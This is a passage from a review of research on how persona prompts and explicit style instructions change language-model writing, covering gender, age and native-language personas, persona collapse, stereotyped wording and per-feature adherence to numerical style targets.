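| Personal pronouns | 12.1% | 10.1% | 8.2% |
| Tentative words | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Family words | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Models differ from people far more than men and women differ from each other. Applicants' use of long words had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points, so GPT-4's average is nearly six standard deviations above theirs. The largest gender gap in the congressional speeches described earlier, in the use of articles, was about half a standard deviation. A persona could therefore shift a text by exactly the right amount for a woman or a man and still leave it far outside the range of human applicants.

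A finding that a model's writing is "closer to men's" or "closer to women's" can be hard to interpret. GPT-4's essays for the public university were closer to men's on 23 of the 29 features that Alvero and colleagues list for gender. But they were closer to men's in how often they mention women and closer to women's in how often they mention men. This is probably because the essays rarely mention either. Only 0.03% of their words refer to women and 0.04% to men, compared with about 0.5% each for applicants. When a model's rate is below both human averages, it is closer to whichever group has the lower average, so the essays can be closer to men's without sounding masculine to a reader.

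Later work with other models found a similar skew in social background. In *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* (2025), a classifier trained on real applications attributed 74% to 90% of model-written essays to applicants with college-educated parents, depending on the model that wrote them. Classifiers also attributed 60% to 95% to private-school applicants, although 85% of the real applicants attended public schools.

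*Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2025) included prompts that, unlike those, told the models whose essay to write. According to GradPilot, a website about college applications, the study compared 30,000 real essays from an engineering school with 87,696 written by eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Some prompts contained only the essay question, while others also gave the applicant's race and gender and said whether the applicant was the first in the family to attend college.

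A classifier could tell essays written with the identity prompt from essays written without it at an F1 of 0.816. GradPilot calls this a small change, but random guessing on two equally large sets would score about 0.5, so the prompt clearly changed the text. Part of the difference may be in content, since a model told it is writing for a first-generation student can mention parents who never went to college. Lee and colleagues nevertheless judge the models hard to steer. A prompt can make essays distinguishable from the default without moving them towards the writing of the group it names. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy* also describes earlier essay research that added parental education, ethnoracial identity and gender to the prompt and found no change in its results.

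### Many personas, little variety

Other researchers ask whether texts written under different personas differ. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 answer 100 creative-writing prompts as 100 different people. Each person had a detailed description, such as a PR manager "with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers", and a coarse one, such as "a PR manager". The models also answered the prompts without a persona.

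One measure is the compression ratio, or how far a file-compression program can shrink the combined texts. Repetitive texts shrink more, so a lower ratio means more varied wording. For DeepSeek-V3, the ratio fell from 2.36 without a persona to 2.30 with coarse personas and 2.27 with detailed ones. For Llama, it fell from 2.77 to 2.71 with either kind. The extra detail made little difference to the ratio, and reading difficulty did not vary significantly more with detailed personas than with coarse ones.

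A plain instruction about length lowered the compression ratio at least as much as the personas did. When the prompt capped the answer at roughly the length of a human answer, Llama's ratio without any persona fell to 2.57 and DeepSeek's to 2.29. Part of the drop comes from length alone, because shorter texts have less repetition to compress. The personas also made some things worse. Llama repeated long phrases across answers more often with them, and DeepSeek's answers became more alike in length.

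Most of these personas were occupations. The measures apply to a whole set of texts, so a more varied set does not show that anyone could match a text to its persona.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, call the loss of variety "persona collapse". A model receives many personas that should lead to different behaviour, but the differences largely disappear. They wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each, including age, gender, country, politics, social class and hobbies. As each persona, eight models filled in a personality questionnaire, judged moral dilemmas and introduced themselves three times. The models were mostly open ones of modest size, several had extra training for role-play, and none was a general-purpose GPT, Claude or Gemini model.

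Xiao and colleagues compared the personas' questionnaire answers with those of 2,058 real Americans. They drew a small neighbourhood around each real person's answers and found that the share of neighbourhoods containing at least one persona ranged from 6% to 80% across models. They also estimated that people's answers varied in 14.4 independent directions, compared with between 4.6 and 7.3 for all but one model. The exception, MiniMax-M2-Her, reached 22.3, but its personas covered only 6% of the human neighbourhoods, so they varied in ways that people do not. Adding more personas barely helped.

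Personas can collapse and still give different answers from one another. The models that followed their assigned personality traits most faithfully greatly exaggerated the difference between people with high and low levels of a trait. In Qwen3-32B the gap averaged 13.7 standard deviations, while psychologists call a gap of two huge. The model's answers reflected the assigned trait level but lost most of the variation around that level.

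The self-introductions are more relevant to writing style. Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the variation in features such as hedging, pronouns and vocabulary came from differences between personas rather than between three texts by the same persona. Averaged over seven features, the share due to persona ranged from 17% in MiniMax-M2-Her to 51% in Qwen3-4B. So the persona affected style, considerably in some models. But Qwen3-4B's consistency came partly from a template, as 14% of its introductions opened with the same sentence frame.

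### Age and gender inside a persona

Xiao and colleagues then asked which of five attributes (politics, gender, country, social class or age) best explained each feature of the introductions. Gender came first in 26 of the 40 combinations of model and feature. Age came first once, for hedging in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

| Feature | Gender strongest | Age strongest | Another attribute strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
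| First-person pronouns | 6 models | 0 | 2 |
| Positive emotion words | 6 models | 0 | 2 |
| Negative emotion words | 5 models | 0 | 3 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 5 models | 0 | 3 |
| Hedging | 4 models | 1 | 3 |

For first-person pronouns in Llama 3.1 8B, gender accounted for 96% of the variation that the five attributes explained. Xiao and colleagues report only these shares, not the total variation explained, so the effect of gender could still be very small. They also don't report its direction, so we don't know whether female personas used more pronouns, as women bloggers do. Some personas were non-binary, and a difference between them and all the others would also count as an effect of gender. Age was added to the calculation last, so any variation it shares with the other attributes was credited to them.

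By a keyword count, 89% of the introductions mentioned the persona's gender and 30% mentioned its age. The gender count may be much too high. Its keywords for men include "he" followed by a space, and if the program searched for raw strings of letters, as the added spaces suggest, every "the" would match. The age keywords are also broad and include "school" and "experienced". A low rate for age would not be a failure if the model implied age through style instead, but the table gives little sign that it did.

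Experiments that change only the gender of the persona are rare. Sahler and Jentzsch (2025) included one in *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts*, which tested ways to make GPT-3.5 express emotions. Their basic instruction named the emotion, as in "Answer the following question expressing disgust." They then added a male persona, a female persona, or the name Paul or Lisa to see whether stereotypes about gender and emotion affected the result. A classifier labeled the emotion expressed in each of the 480 answers.

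The plain instruction scored 0.738 and the best persona, Paul, scored 0.739, a difference of less than one answer in 480. The other gender cues did not improve the score, and personas generally lowered it. Six human-written examples raised the score to 0.785, so the model had room to improve. In this experiment, a gendered persona added nothing useful to an instruction that already named the desired tone. The classifier checked only whether the text conveyed disgust, so the results don't show whether Paul and Lisa expressed it in different words.

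Gender labels can alter wording in other tasks. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that versions of a prompt with a female label led to more affectionate, polite and communal language than versions with a male label, consistently across models. The gap was larger in GPT-5's messages than in GPT-4.1's, so newer models are not necessarily less affected by the label. But the woman in a prompt may be the message's reader rather than its writer, and writing more warmly to women does not show that a model would write differently as a woman.

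### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. The college-essay study used a classifier to compare text generated with and without an identity in the prompt, and found a difference. The studies of Reddit profiles and children's conversations add a human standard, which text generated for child personas met fairly well and text for adult personas met about half the time. The work on diversity and collapse compares personas with each other. A model that added the same awkward cheerfulness to every persona could pass the first comparison but would fail the other two.

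The wording of a persona prompt also matters. Malik and colleagues told the model to use the persona's language style, whereas Xiao and colleagues told it to "speak entirely from this perspective" and said that its thoughts, judgments and reasoning should reflect the identity. A model could follow the second prompt by changing its opinions but not its sentence structure. Some personas also include samples of speech, such as the example phrases in the conventional personas in *Back in Style*. Researchers rarely treat these differences in wording as a variable. For instance, the classification in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* does not record whether a prompt includes instructions on how to write.

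It is harder to determine how much the prompt's wording matters, because studies with different prompts also used different models, tasks and measures. Malik and colleagues used three wordings but averaged the results across them, and all three were instructions about style. The missing experiment is to give one model the same request twice, once with "You are 70 years old" and once with "Write as a 70-year-old would", and measure the same features in both texts.

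Genre and task limit how much any prompt wording can change the voice of a text. A Reddit comment or a child's reply can be written in many voices, but an admission essay requires a particular one, and a meal plan in a data format has almost no voice. Kambhatla and colleagues found that a model's answers under a detailed persona and a coarse one were more similar when the writing prompt was longer, with a correlation of 0.36. They interpret this as detailed instructions overriding the persona.

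The effect of a persona can also be hard to separate from the effect of the task. In *Tracing Linguistic Footprints of ChatGPT Across Tasks, Domains and Personas*, Shaitarova, Bauer and colleagues had GPT-3.5 continue articles with no special persona, explain them as an assistant, nurse or academic, and write new ones as a journalist, nurse or academic. In English, 37 to 42 of 75 linguistic features differed significantly between any two of these conditions. Since the task changed along with the persona, either or both could have caused the differences. All three kinds of text also differed from the human originals on 42 to 45 features, so none was close to human writing despite the large differences in style between them.

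The effect of a persona also varies by model. Of the three models that Malik and colleagues tested with identical prompts, Llama 3 matched Gen Z best and millennials worst. In the self-introductions, style followed the persona most closely in the smallest Qwen model and least closely in MiniMax-M2-Her, which its maker built for role-play. These systems are older or smaller than the best models of late 2026, and neither size nor role-play training has so far reliably predicted which models write differently when given a persona.

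## Writing like a group and writing like a stereotype of it

A persona can move a text towards the way a group writes, or towards the way people imagine it writes. The two are hard to tell apart when they change the text in the same direction, because a model can exaggerate a real feature of the group's writing.

A stereotype is a feature that readers associate with a group more strongly than its members' actual use of it justifies. It may exaggerate a real difference or have no real difference behind it. Congressmen used more articles than congresswomen, but only by about half a percentage point, and hardly any reader thinks of "the" as a masculine word. A model that reproduced this gap would be copying a small, real difference rather than a stereotype. By contrast, many people expect women to hedge more, but the congresswomen used slightly fewer tentative words than the men. A model that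 made a female senator say "perhaps" in every paragraph would match that expectation but not the speeches.

Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues, in *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"*, looked for such mismatches in human readers. Using social media posts, they identified words and phrases that lead people to misjudge a writer's gender, age, education or politics. Like the readers in Flekova and colleagues' study, these readers were often right but gave too much weight to some stereotypical signals.

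We can call a generated text stereotyped only if we know how often the group uses a linguistic feature, how strongly readers associate that feature with the group, and how often the model uses it. Studies of personas usually measure only the last of these.

### Slang in a teenager's exam answer

Suppose a model has to answer an exam question as a 17-year-old and writes that happiness is "lowkey a vibe". Whether the slang is a stereotype depends on how often teenagers use slang in exams rather than with friends. Lee collected one boy's exam answer, which began, "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations", and used no slang. But we can't judge from one deliberately untypical answer how common it is for teenagers to avoid slang in exams.

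Slang can be both a real clue to an author's age and a stereotype. Suppose, as an invented example, that 4% of teenagers' exam answers and 1% of adults' answers contain slang, and that teenagers write half of all answers. An answer with slang then has an 80% chance of being a teenager's. An answer without slang still has a 49% chance, so the lack of slang is almost no evidence of an adult author. A model that put slang into every teenager's answer would use it 25 times as often as teenagers do. Readers would usually guess the age correctly, so a model could score above the human level on ExpressivityBench by exaggerating in this way.

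The same word could be an accurate imitation in a message to a friend, because people use different registers in chats and exams. A persona prompt that gives an age but no situation doesn't specify which register the person is writing in.

### What models associate with age

Lee's matching test, described earlier, gives some idea of how models connect style with age. In a separate condition, Lee withheld the three candidate labels and asked for each author's age. For the boy's answer, Lee accepted an estimate within three years of 17 or a range that included it.

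| Model | Correct matches, all three answers | Correct free estimates of the boy's age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 0% |

Random matching would get a third of the answers right, so the bottom three models did no better than chance. But when they wrongly attributed the boy's formal answer to an adult, they chose the 28-year-old woman 72 times and the 45-year-old man 34 times. The labels combine age with gender, so some of these errors could reflect an association between hedging and women. Age probably matters too, because none of the three ever estimated the boy's age correctly without the labels.

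A model can match well by comparing three answers and ruling out labels, even if it doesn't know how 17-year-olds write. This may explain the gap between Claude Fable 5's two scores. The model's matching accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when Lee said that the answers came from a community-college biology final, but stayed at 94% when Lee called the source a written survey. The word "college" may have made a 17-year-old author seem less likely, though Lee did not test this.

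The models' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The three least accurate models reported average confidence of 73% to 88%, and Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A model could also describe the problem without avoiding it. After learning the true ages, DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, more than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy.

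These results come from three short answers on one topic, and Lee did not give the test to human readers, who might do badly too. Recognising an author is also a different task from writing as one. A model that treats formality as a sign of age might write teenagers too casually, but a model that correctly matches the boy's answer might also produce slang when a prompt tells it to be 17.

### Writing to a group

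Models change their style when a prompt names the reader's age or gender. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2.1 for 50-word messages encouraging a group, such as women aged 18 to 24, to support either clean energy or fossil fuels. The main set of prompts also gave a theme, such as patriotism, and a US region, but none of them mentioned style. Each model wrote 440 of these messages.

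All three models wrote less formally to young adults than to people aged 65 and over. A classifier's formality scores for the two groups differed by 7 percentage points for GPT-4o, 11 for Mistral and 13 for Llama. The adjectives most typical of GPT-4o's messages included "fresh" and "dynamic" for the youngest group and "warm" and "dear" for the oldest.

All three models also sounded more certain when they wrote to men. Islam counted certainty markers (*C*), such as "will" and "must", and hedges (*H*), such as "might" and "could". The score, (*C* − *H*)/(*C* + *H*), runs from −1 for only hedges to 1 for only certainty markers. GPT-4o averaged −0.06 for men and −0.19 for women, and the gaps for the other two models were similar.

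Based on the published test statistics, these gaps are 0.28 to 0.35 standard deviations. A reader who knew only a message's certainty score would guess the audience's gender correctly about 56% or 57% of the time, so the effect is about as weak as many differences between men's and women's own writing. The measure is also crude because it counts "can" as a hedge. The phrase "together, we can power our homes" therefore lowers a message's certainty score, though few readers would hear doubt in it.

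Islam's evidence on warmth is weaker. In an early round of 16 messages per model, Islam compared each age group with the other three using an odds ratio, which is above 1 when the group gets more than its share of warm words. For every model, the published ratios are above 1 for all four groups, and some are above 6. These ratios can't all be right, because the four groups can't all get more than their share.

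Human campaigners also write differently to students and pensioners, and Islam did not compare the models' messages with theirs, so the differences between audiences may not be stereotypes. The results do show that stating an age can change a model's formality without any instruction about style. But the age was the reader's, and a model that writes casually to 20-year-olds might not write casually when asked to write as a 20-year-old.

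### Generational personas that stay generic

Asking a model to write as a persona can change its writing only superficially. In *Simulating Identity, Propagating Bias*, Sommerauer, Rambelli and Caselli (2025) assigned 11 of Malik and colleagues' personas, including the four generations, to six Llama and Qwen models. As each persona, the models wrote short texts about a person with a particular trait. The trait fit a stereotype (a German who is always on time), contradicted it (a German who is not always on time) or was unrelated to it (a German who hates mice).

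Social psychologists have found that people describe behaviour more abstractly when it fits their expectations of a group. "She is punctual" presents punctuality as part of someone's character, whereas "she arrived at nine" reports an event. Sommerauer and colleagues therefore measured abstraction. They scored how concrete the words were from 1 to 5, and also measured how specific the words were and how often the text used negations.

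The generational personas barely changed the concreteness scores. For stereotypical traits, the average shift from the same model's plain assistant was 0.01 points or less in three of the six models, and the largest was 0.09, in Llama 3.1 8B. The personas also did not write more concretely about their own generation, as they should have if they reproduced an insider's perspective. In the largest Llama model's texts about millennials, the millennial persona scored 3.02 and the other generations' personas scored between 3.03 and 3.07.

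The surface wording did vary. Sommerauer and colleagues compared each persona's texts with the assistant's using a measure of shared word sequences that equals 1 for identical texts. Texts from the generational personas averaged between 0.36 and 0.51, depending on the model. Some of this variation may not come from the persona, since a model can word its answer differently each time it receives the same prompt.

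Sommerauer and colleagues conclude that the texts are stereotyped whatever the persona, because all of them are fairly abstract. The evidence that the texts are generic is stronger than the evidence that they are stereotyped. The theory predicts more abstract language for expected behaviour than for unexpected behaviour, but the models used almost the same level of abstraction for both. The comparison with human writing is also inexact, because it uses Reddit comments in which people describe stereotypes that are true of themselves. Those comments averaged 3.35 for concreteness, compared with about 3 for the models' texts. Without texts by real millennials on the same task, we can't tell whether the millennial persona should have been more concrete or less.

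### Names, labels and interviews

The way a prompt introduces a persona also affects how stereotyped the output is. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* tests this with five open models and 15 groups (women, men and nonbinary people from each of five racial or ethnic categories). It does not test age.

The prompts assigned the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman") or through an interview in which the persona had already answered questions about its race and gender. They identified the group by a title and surname ("Ms. Hernandez"), a plain label ("a Hispanic woman") or a label with its category ("a person of gender 'female'"). The researchers tried all nine combinations. For each prompt, they collected 100 self-descriptions and 100 social media profiles, and also had the personas answer survey questions.

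They then looked for marked words, which appear significantly more often in one group's texts than in a reference group's (white people for race, men for gender). The most frequent marked words for white women included "blonde", "wavy" and "yoga", and those for white men included "stubble", "beer" and "computer". These words are about appearance and interests, so a model could avoid them all without changing how it builds sentences.

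Names and interviews produced the fewest marked words in every model. In most cases, they also reduced the differences between groups in the number of marked words. In Llama 3.3 70B's self-descriptions, the standard deviation between groups was about 14 when the prompt assigned the role directly with a plain label. Using a name lowered it by about 6, and using an interview by about 5. Larger models did not produce fewer marked words. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B produced the most, and OLMo 2 7B, one of the two smallest models, produced the fewest.

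Switching languages was the most extreme response to a label. When told to "think of" a Hispanic person, OLMo 2 32B wrote 98.8% of the self-descriptions in another language, even though all the prompts were in English. When the prompt used a surname or an interview, it wrote almost all of them in English. Llama 3.1 8B, however, still wrote 12.6% in another language when the prompt combined a plain label with an interview.

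The researchers suspect that explicit labels provoke stereotypes because the training data connects them more directly with statements about groups, while surnames presumably appear more often in texts about individuals. They did not test this explanation. Names can also suggest the wrong identity. Surnames common among Black Americans sometimes led a model to describe a French person, such as a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris.

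Fewer marked words can also mean that the persona had less effect. A classifier the researchers trained to tell the groups' texts apart did worse with names and interviews, so these prompts weakened the demographic signal along with the stereotypes. The researchers consider this an improvement, arguing that a self-description should not differ merely because of the writer's race or gender. It may be a drawback for a novelist who wants readers to recognise that a narrator is female.

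In the survey task, the researchers compared the personas with real people, though on opinions rather than style. They measured the distance between the personas' answers and those of real Americans from the same groups. For OLMo 2 7B, the model with the best match, the distance was 0.14 for a direct role with a plain label and 0.12 for an interview with a plain label, compared with 0.25 for random answers. With names, it was 0.14 in all three formats. In this model, interviews brought the answers slightly closer to real people's, but names did not, even though names had reduced the marked words.

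Names may be weaker cues. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) told seven models about the user's age, gender or race in six ways, including names, explicit statements and earlier conversations. Highly explicit cues generally led to larger differences between groups. Average answers were similar across the six cues, but the gaps between groups varied, so testing only one cue can mislead about how a model treats a group. These personas described the person asking for help, not an author for the model to imitate.

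Names could also signal age. Weeber and colleagues chose names from North Carolina voter records and used a name for an age group only if about 90% of the people with that name were in that group. Such a name could therefore replace "You are 70 years old" in a persona prompt, although the model might not infer the age from it.

### A native-speaker persona and native-language answers

Researchers can check a native-language persona in a way they cannot check an age or gender persona, because a model that can answer in English as "a native Korean speaker" can also answer in Korean. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, compared the two kinds of answer for 12 languages and eight models, using 600 questions from an online forum about problems with friends, partners, relatives and colleagues. In the native-language version, the model received a translated question,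 answered in that language, and then translated its answer into English so that Won and Hu could measure both versions in the same way.

One question was about a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5 suggested adding "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack" when it answered in Korean, but suggested warning him that "we're not solving anything" when it answered in English as a Korean speaker.

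The table shows how far, in standard deviations, each version moved from the model's ordinary English answers. GPT-4o rated emotional expressiveness and social attunement (attention to feelings and relationships). The other two measures come from LIWC, the word-counting tool.

| Measure | Native language, all models | Persona, all models | Native language, GPT-5.5 | Persona, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
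| Social attunement | −0.38 | −0.59 | −0.71 | −0.26 |
| Emotional expressiveness | −0.30 | −0.48 | −0.42 | −0.17 |
| Tentative words | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| Positive tone | 0.00 | +0.18 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

Averaged over all the models, the persona moved social attunement and emotional expressiveness in the same direction as the native language did, but more than 1.5 times as far. It also added a positive tone that the native-language answers lacked. The persona's advice contained more words about helping and belonging than those answers did, but it was less concrete and, by GPT-4o's ratings, less attentive to people's feelings.

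GPT-5.5 showed the reverse pattern on the two rated measures, where its persona answers moved less than half as far as its native-language answers. Claude Opus 4.6's persona answers also moved less on both measures. A persona can therefore exaggerate a difference in one model and understate it in another, so no single correction would work for all models.

The persona also changed the models' recommendations less than the native languages did. When the models had to choose between confronting the other person, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach, they chose confrontation in 34.1% of cases in ordinary English, 32.3% with the persona and 28.8% in the native languages.

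Won and Hu caution that they did not compare either version with advice from real speakers, so the model's answers in Korean may not resemble what Koreans would say. Translation could also have altered the style, though the main differences remained when Won and Hu kept only the questions that translation had changed least. Even this imperfect check is unavailable for age, because 70-year-olds have no separate language in which a model could answer.

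## What explicit style instructions achieve, and where they fail

The most basic test of an explicit style instruction is stylistic adherence, or whether the text has the requested features. Models reliably produce some features but not others. The few studies that compare style instructions with descriptions of people have produced conflicting results about which works better.

### Eight customers, each written two ways

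The most favourable evidence comes from *Back in Style*, the study of simulated customers mentioned earlier. Researchers at the software company Dialpad created eight customers, none of whom represents an age group or a gender: an Anxious Inquirer, a Busy Multitasker, a Frustrated Complainer, a Methodical Researcher, a Social Chatterbox, a Tech-Savvy Expert, a Technophobe and a Vague Storyteller.

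The researchers wrote two prompts for each customer. The descriptive prompt for the Anxious Inquirer describes the customer as "hesitant and nervous", lists traits such as "Apologetic" and gives sample phrases, including "Are you sure this is the right button to click?" The rate-based prompt sets hedging, politeness and questions to "high" and message length to "medium". It also includes a backstory, numerical settings for the customer's emotions and certainty, and a block of rules, some of which restate the style targets as commands while others forbid the habits of a helpful assistant.

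Each model played every customer in five scenarios with each of five service agents, in fields such as healthcare and real estate. The researchers removed failed conversations, which left 4,103, and analysed only the customer's side of each.

The study measured adherence with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of the targets with the order of the results. Suppose four customers have hedging targets of none, low, medium and high, and they use 0.5, 1.2, 1.0 and 2.4 hedges per 100 words. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, and the low and medium customers are reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A score of 0 means the results have no relation to the targets, and a negative score means they tend to run in the opposite direction. The study used a version that allows for ties because eight customers share four levels. With two customers at each level, even a perfect order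 would score only about 0.93.

Another measure shows whether the customers are distinguishable, whatever their targets were. A program counts short sequences of characters in each conversation and uses the counts to calculate how similar any two conversations are. The score, called AUC, is the probability that two conversations by the same customer are more similar than two by different customers. Suppose customers A and B have two conversations each. The similarity is 0.62 for the A pair, 0.45 for the B pair, and 0.50, 0.47, 0.44 and 0.40 for the four mixed pairs. The A pair scores higher than all four mixed pairs and the B pair scores higher than two of them, so the AUC is 6/8, or 0.75.

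| Model | Adherence, description | Adherence, rates | AUC, description | AUC, rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.194 | 0.428 | 0.483 | 0.593 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.153 | 0.573 | 0.449 | 0.636 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.315 | 0.604 | 0.509 | 0.651 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.368 | 0.521 | 0.517 | 0.612 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.236 | 0.634 | 0.565 | 0.670 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, high reasoning | −0.041 | 0.014 | 0.481 | 0.482 |
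| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.089 | −0.065 | 0.403 | 0.426 |
| GPT-4o, speaking aloud | 0.255 | 0.489 | 0.477 | 0.608 |

The rate-based prompts clearly improved both scores for the OpenAI and Claude models, including the one that spoke. They made almost no difference for the Gemini and Gemma models, whose customers did not reliably write longer messages when the target was higher. The researchers suspect that these model families' training is responsible but did not test this. A technical problem in passing the prompts to these models could produce a similar result.

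An AUC of 0.5 normally indicates chance, but the chance level in this experiment may be lower. Each customer went through each scenario once, so two conversations by the same customer never share a scenario, while a fifth of the pairs from different customers do. If all the customers wrote alike and a shared scenario always made conversations more similar, the AUC would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. This could explain why the Gemini and Gemma scores lie between 0.40 and 0.48. The problem affects both prompts equally, so they can still be compared.

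### Why the rate-based prompts did better

The adherence scores favour the rate-based prompts by design, because they measure whether customers follow targets that only those prompts state in full. A model with the descriptive prompt has to infer most of those targets. The AUC also improved, and it is a fairer test because it does not depend on the eight chosen features.

The two prompts also differ in several ways, so the results do not isolate the effect of the rates. The researchers tested one difference by removing the block of rules and rerunning GPT-5 mini.

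| Measure | Description | Rates without rules | Rates with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.453 | 0.518 | 0.652 |
| Adherence | 0.181 | 0.489 | 0.619 |

Without the rules, the prompt still achieved 70% of the gain in adherence but only a third of the gain in AUC. Stating the levels was enough to put the customers in roughly the right order, but making them clearly distinguishable depended more on the rules. The researchers think the rules keep the model from returning to its usual helpful voice. Both versions included the backstory and emotional settings, so their contribution is unknown.

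Customers with conspicuous habits, such as the Anxious Inquirer, were the easiest to recognise. The Busy Multitasker and the Tech-Savvy Expert, whose styles consist mostly of leaving things out, were indistinguishable from the others in every model. The same could happen with age. Telling a model to use slang may make its text distinctive, but telling it to write plainly, as many 40-year-olds do at work, may not.

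Higher scores did not make the customers sound natural. Models often met a politeness target by repeating "Thank you so much!" and a filler target by starting a sentence with "um". In a small blind comparison, two annotators mostly preferred the rate-based conversations from Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, but leaned towards the descriptive version for the Frustrated Complainer.

A similar experiment with numerical profiles was less successful at making personas distinct. In *PILOT*, Cisar, Sheffield and colleagues (2025) had three models write letters, social media posts and other texts as 25 personas, such as "an academic researcher". They gave the models a description of the persona, a profile that scored features such as pronoun use and sentence complexity from 0 to 100, or both. Another model, rather than a human expert, had set the scores based on example texts.

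The profiles reduced awkward phrases in which the persona announced its own identity. But when a program grouped the texts by similarity, the groups matched the 210 writing requests much better than the personas. On a scale where 1 means that every group contains texts from a single request, profiles alone scored 0.89 to 0.96 and descriptions scored 0.71 to 0.77. The corresponding score for personas stayed below 0.20 with every kind of prompt. The profiles therefore made answers to the same request more alike without making each persona recognisable. Cisar and colleagues measured similarity differently from the Dialpad researchers and used personas with less contrasting styles, so both results can be right.

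### Which features follow instructions

The Dialpad study also reports adherence for each feature separately.

| Feature | GPT-5 mini, description | GPT-5 mini, rates | Claude Opus 5, description | Claude Opus 5, rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms such as "lol" | 0.00 | 0.84 | −0.03 | 0.56 |
| Fillers | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| Words in capitals | −0.13 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Hedging | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
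| Message length | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| Politeness | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Questions | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Positive or negative feeling | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The gains were largest for features that an assistant rarely uses on its own, such as acronyms and fillers. A description alone was enough to vary politeness. The use of questions improved little, possibly because customers spend much of a service conversation answering the agent. Acronyms and capitals, two of the most responsive features, are also easy for a reader to notice and for a model to overuse.

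More abstract features are harder to control. Olar's *LLM Output Compliance with Handcrafted Linguistic Features* tested ten features with five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models had to rewrite an extract from the novel *Tristram Shandy* to match the average features of 1,000 CNN articles, and a sonnet by Oscar Wilde to match those of 1,000 Yelp reviews. Each model rewrote the text ten times with the numerical targets and ten times without them.

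For the news articles, the targets brought every model closer to the right number of words and sentences. Dividing the published distances by √10 gives a typical improvement per text of about 320 words for Command R+ and 40 for GPT-4o. For reading difficulty, only three models came closer to the target school grade, and only two came closer to the target for the age at which people usually learn the words. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was among the best at matching length, was about 1.3 grades further from the target with instructions than without.

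School grade is harder to target because the score combines two features:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

A text with 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade level of 5.6, and so does one with 18 words per sentence and 1.2 syllables per word. A model asked for a specific grade level has to balance both features, and the result can still have the wrong style. An instruction to use 12-word sentences and short words is easier to follow and to check.

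Olar also names lexical variation, or how many different words a text uses, as hard to control. The news results only partly support this, since all five models came closer to the targets for varied adjectives and verbs. They may have done so by writing texts of the right length, because a longer text has room for more different words. For the Yelp reviews, texts written with the instructions mostly matched the targets less well than texts written without them, especially on the abstract features. The sonnet may have caused much of that failure, since there was only one text to rewrite for each style.

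Controlling several features at once is harder than controlling one. The survey *From Instruction to Output* (2026) concludes that prompts control single qualities such as formality well, but that combined requirements often conflict and the model favours one over another. In an early test, *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control* (2024), Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a real author's levels for dozens of features, including pronoun and article frequencies. Each level covered about a tenth of the authors' texts. The model hit the right level only 22% of the time on average. A much smaller model that they had trained on such targets did better.

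Instructions can also change features that nobody named. Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, had GPT-4 write two versions of 427 requests that people had typed to a chatbot, such as for help with a job application. One version added hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and adjectives such as "lovely", which earlier research associates with women. The other removed or replaced them. GPT-4 changed all four features as asked, but the versions with the added features also contained 7 to 60 times as many politeness markers.

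Human raters scored the rewritten requests 3.84 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.37 for real ones. This may be partly because the rewrites combined hedges with tag questions, which few people would do in one request. Hedges appeared in only about 5% of the real chatbot requests that Van Koevering and Field checked, and tag questions in less than 1%. Their choice of features is also open to question, since the congresswomen described earlier used slightly fewer tentative words than the congressmen. The study didn't test a persona prompt, so it doesn't show whether "write as a woman" would have done better or worse.

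### When a style guide did worse than a label

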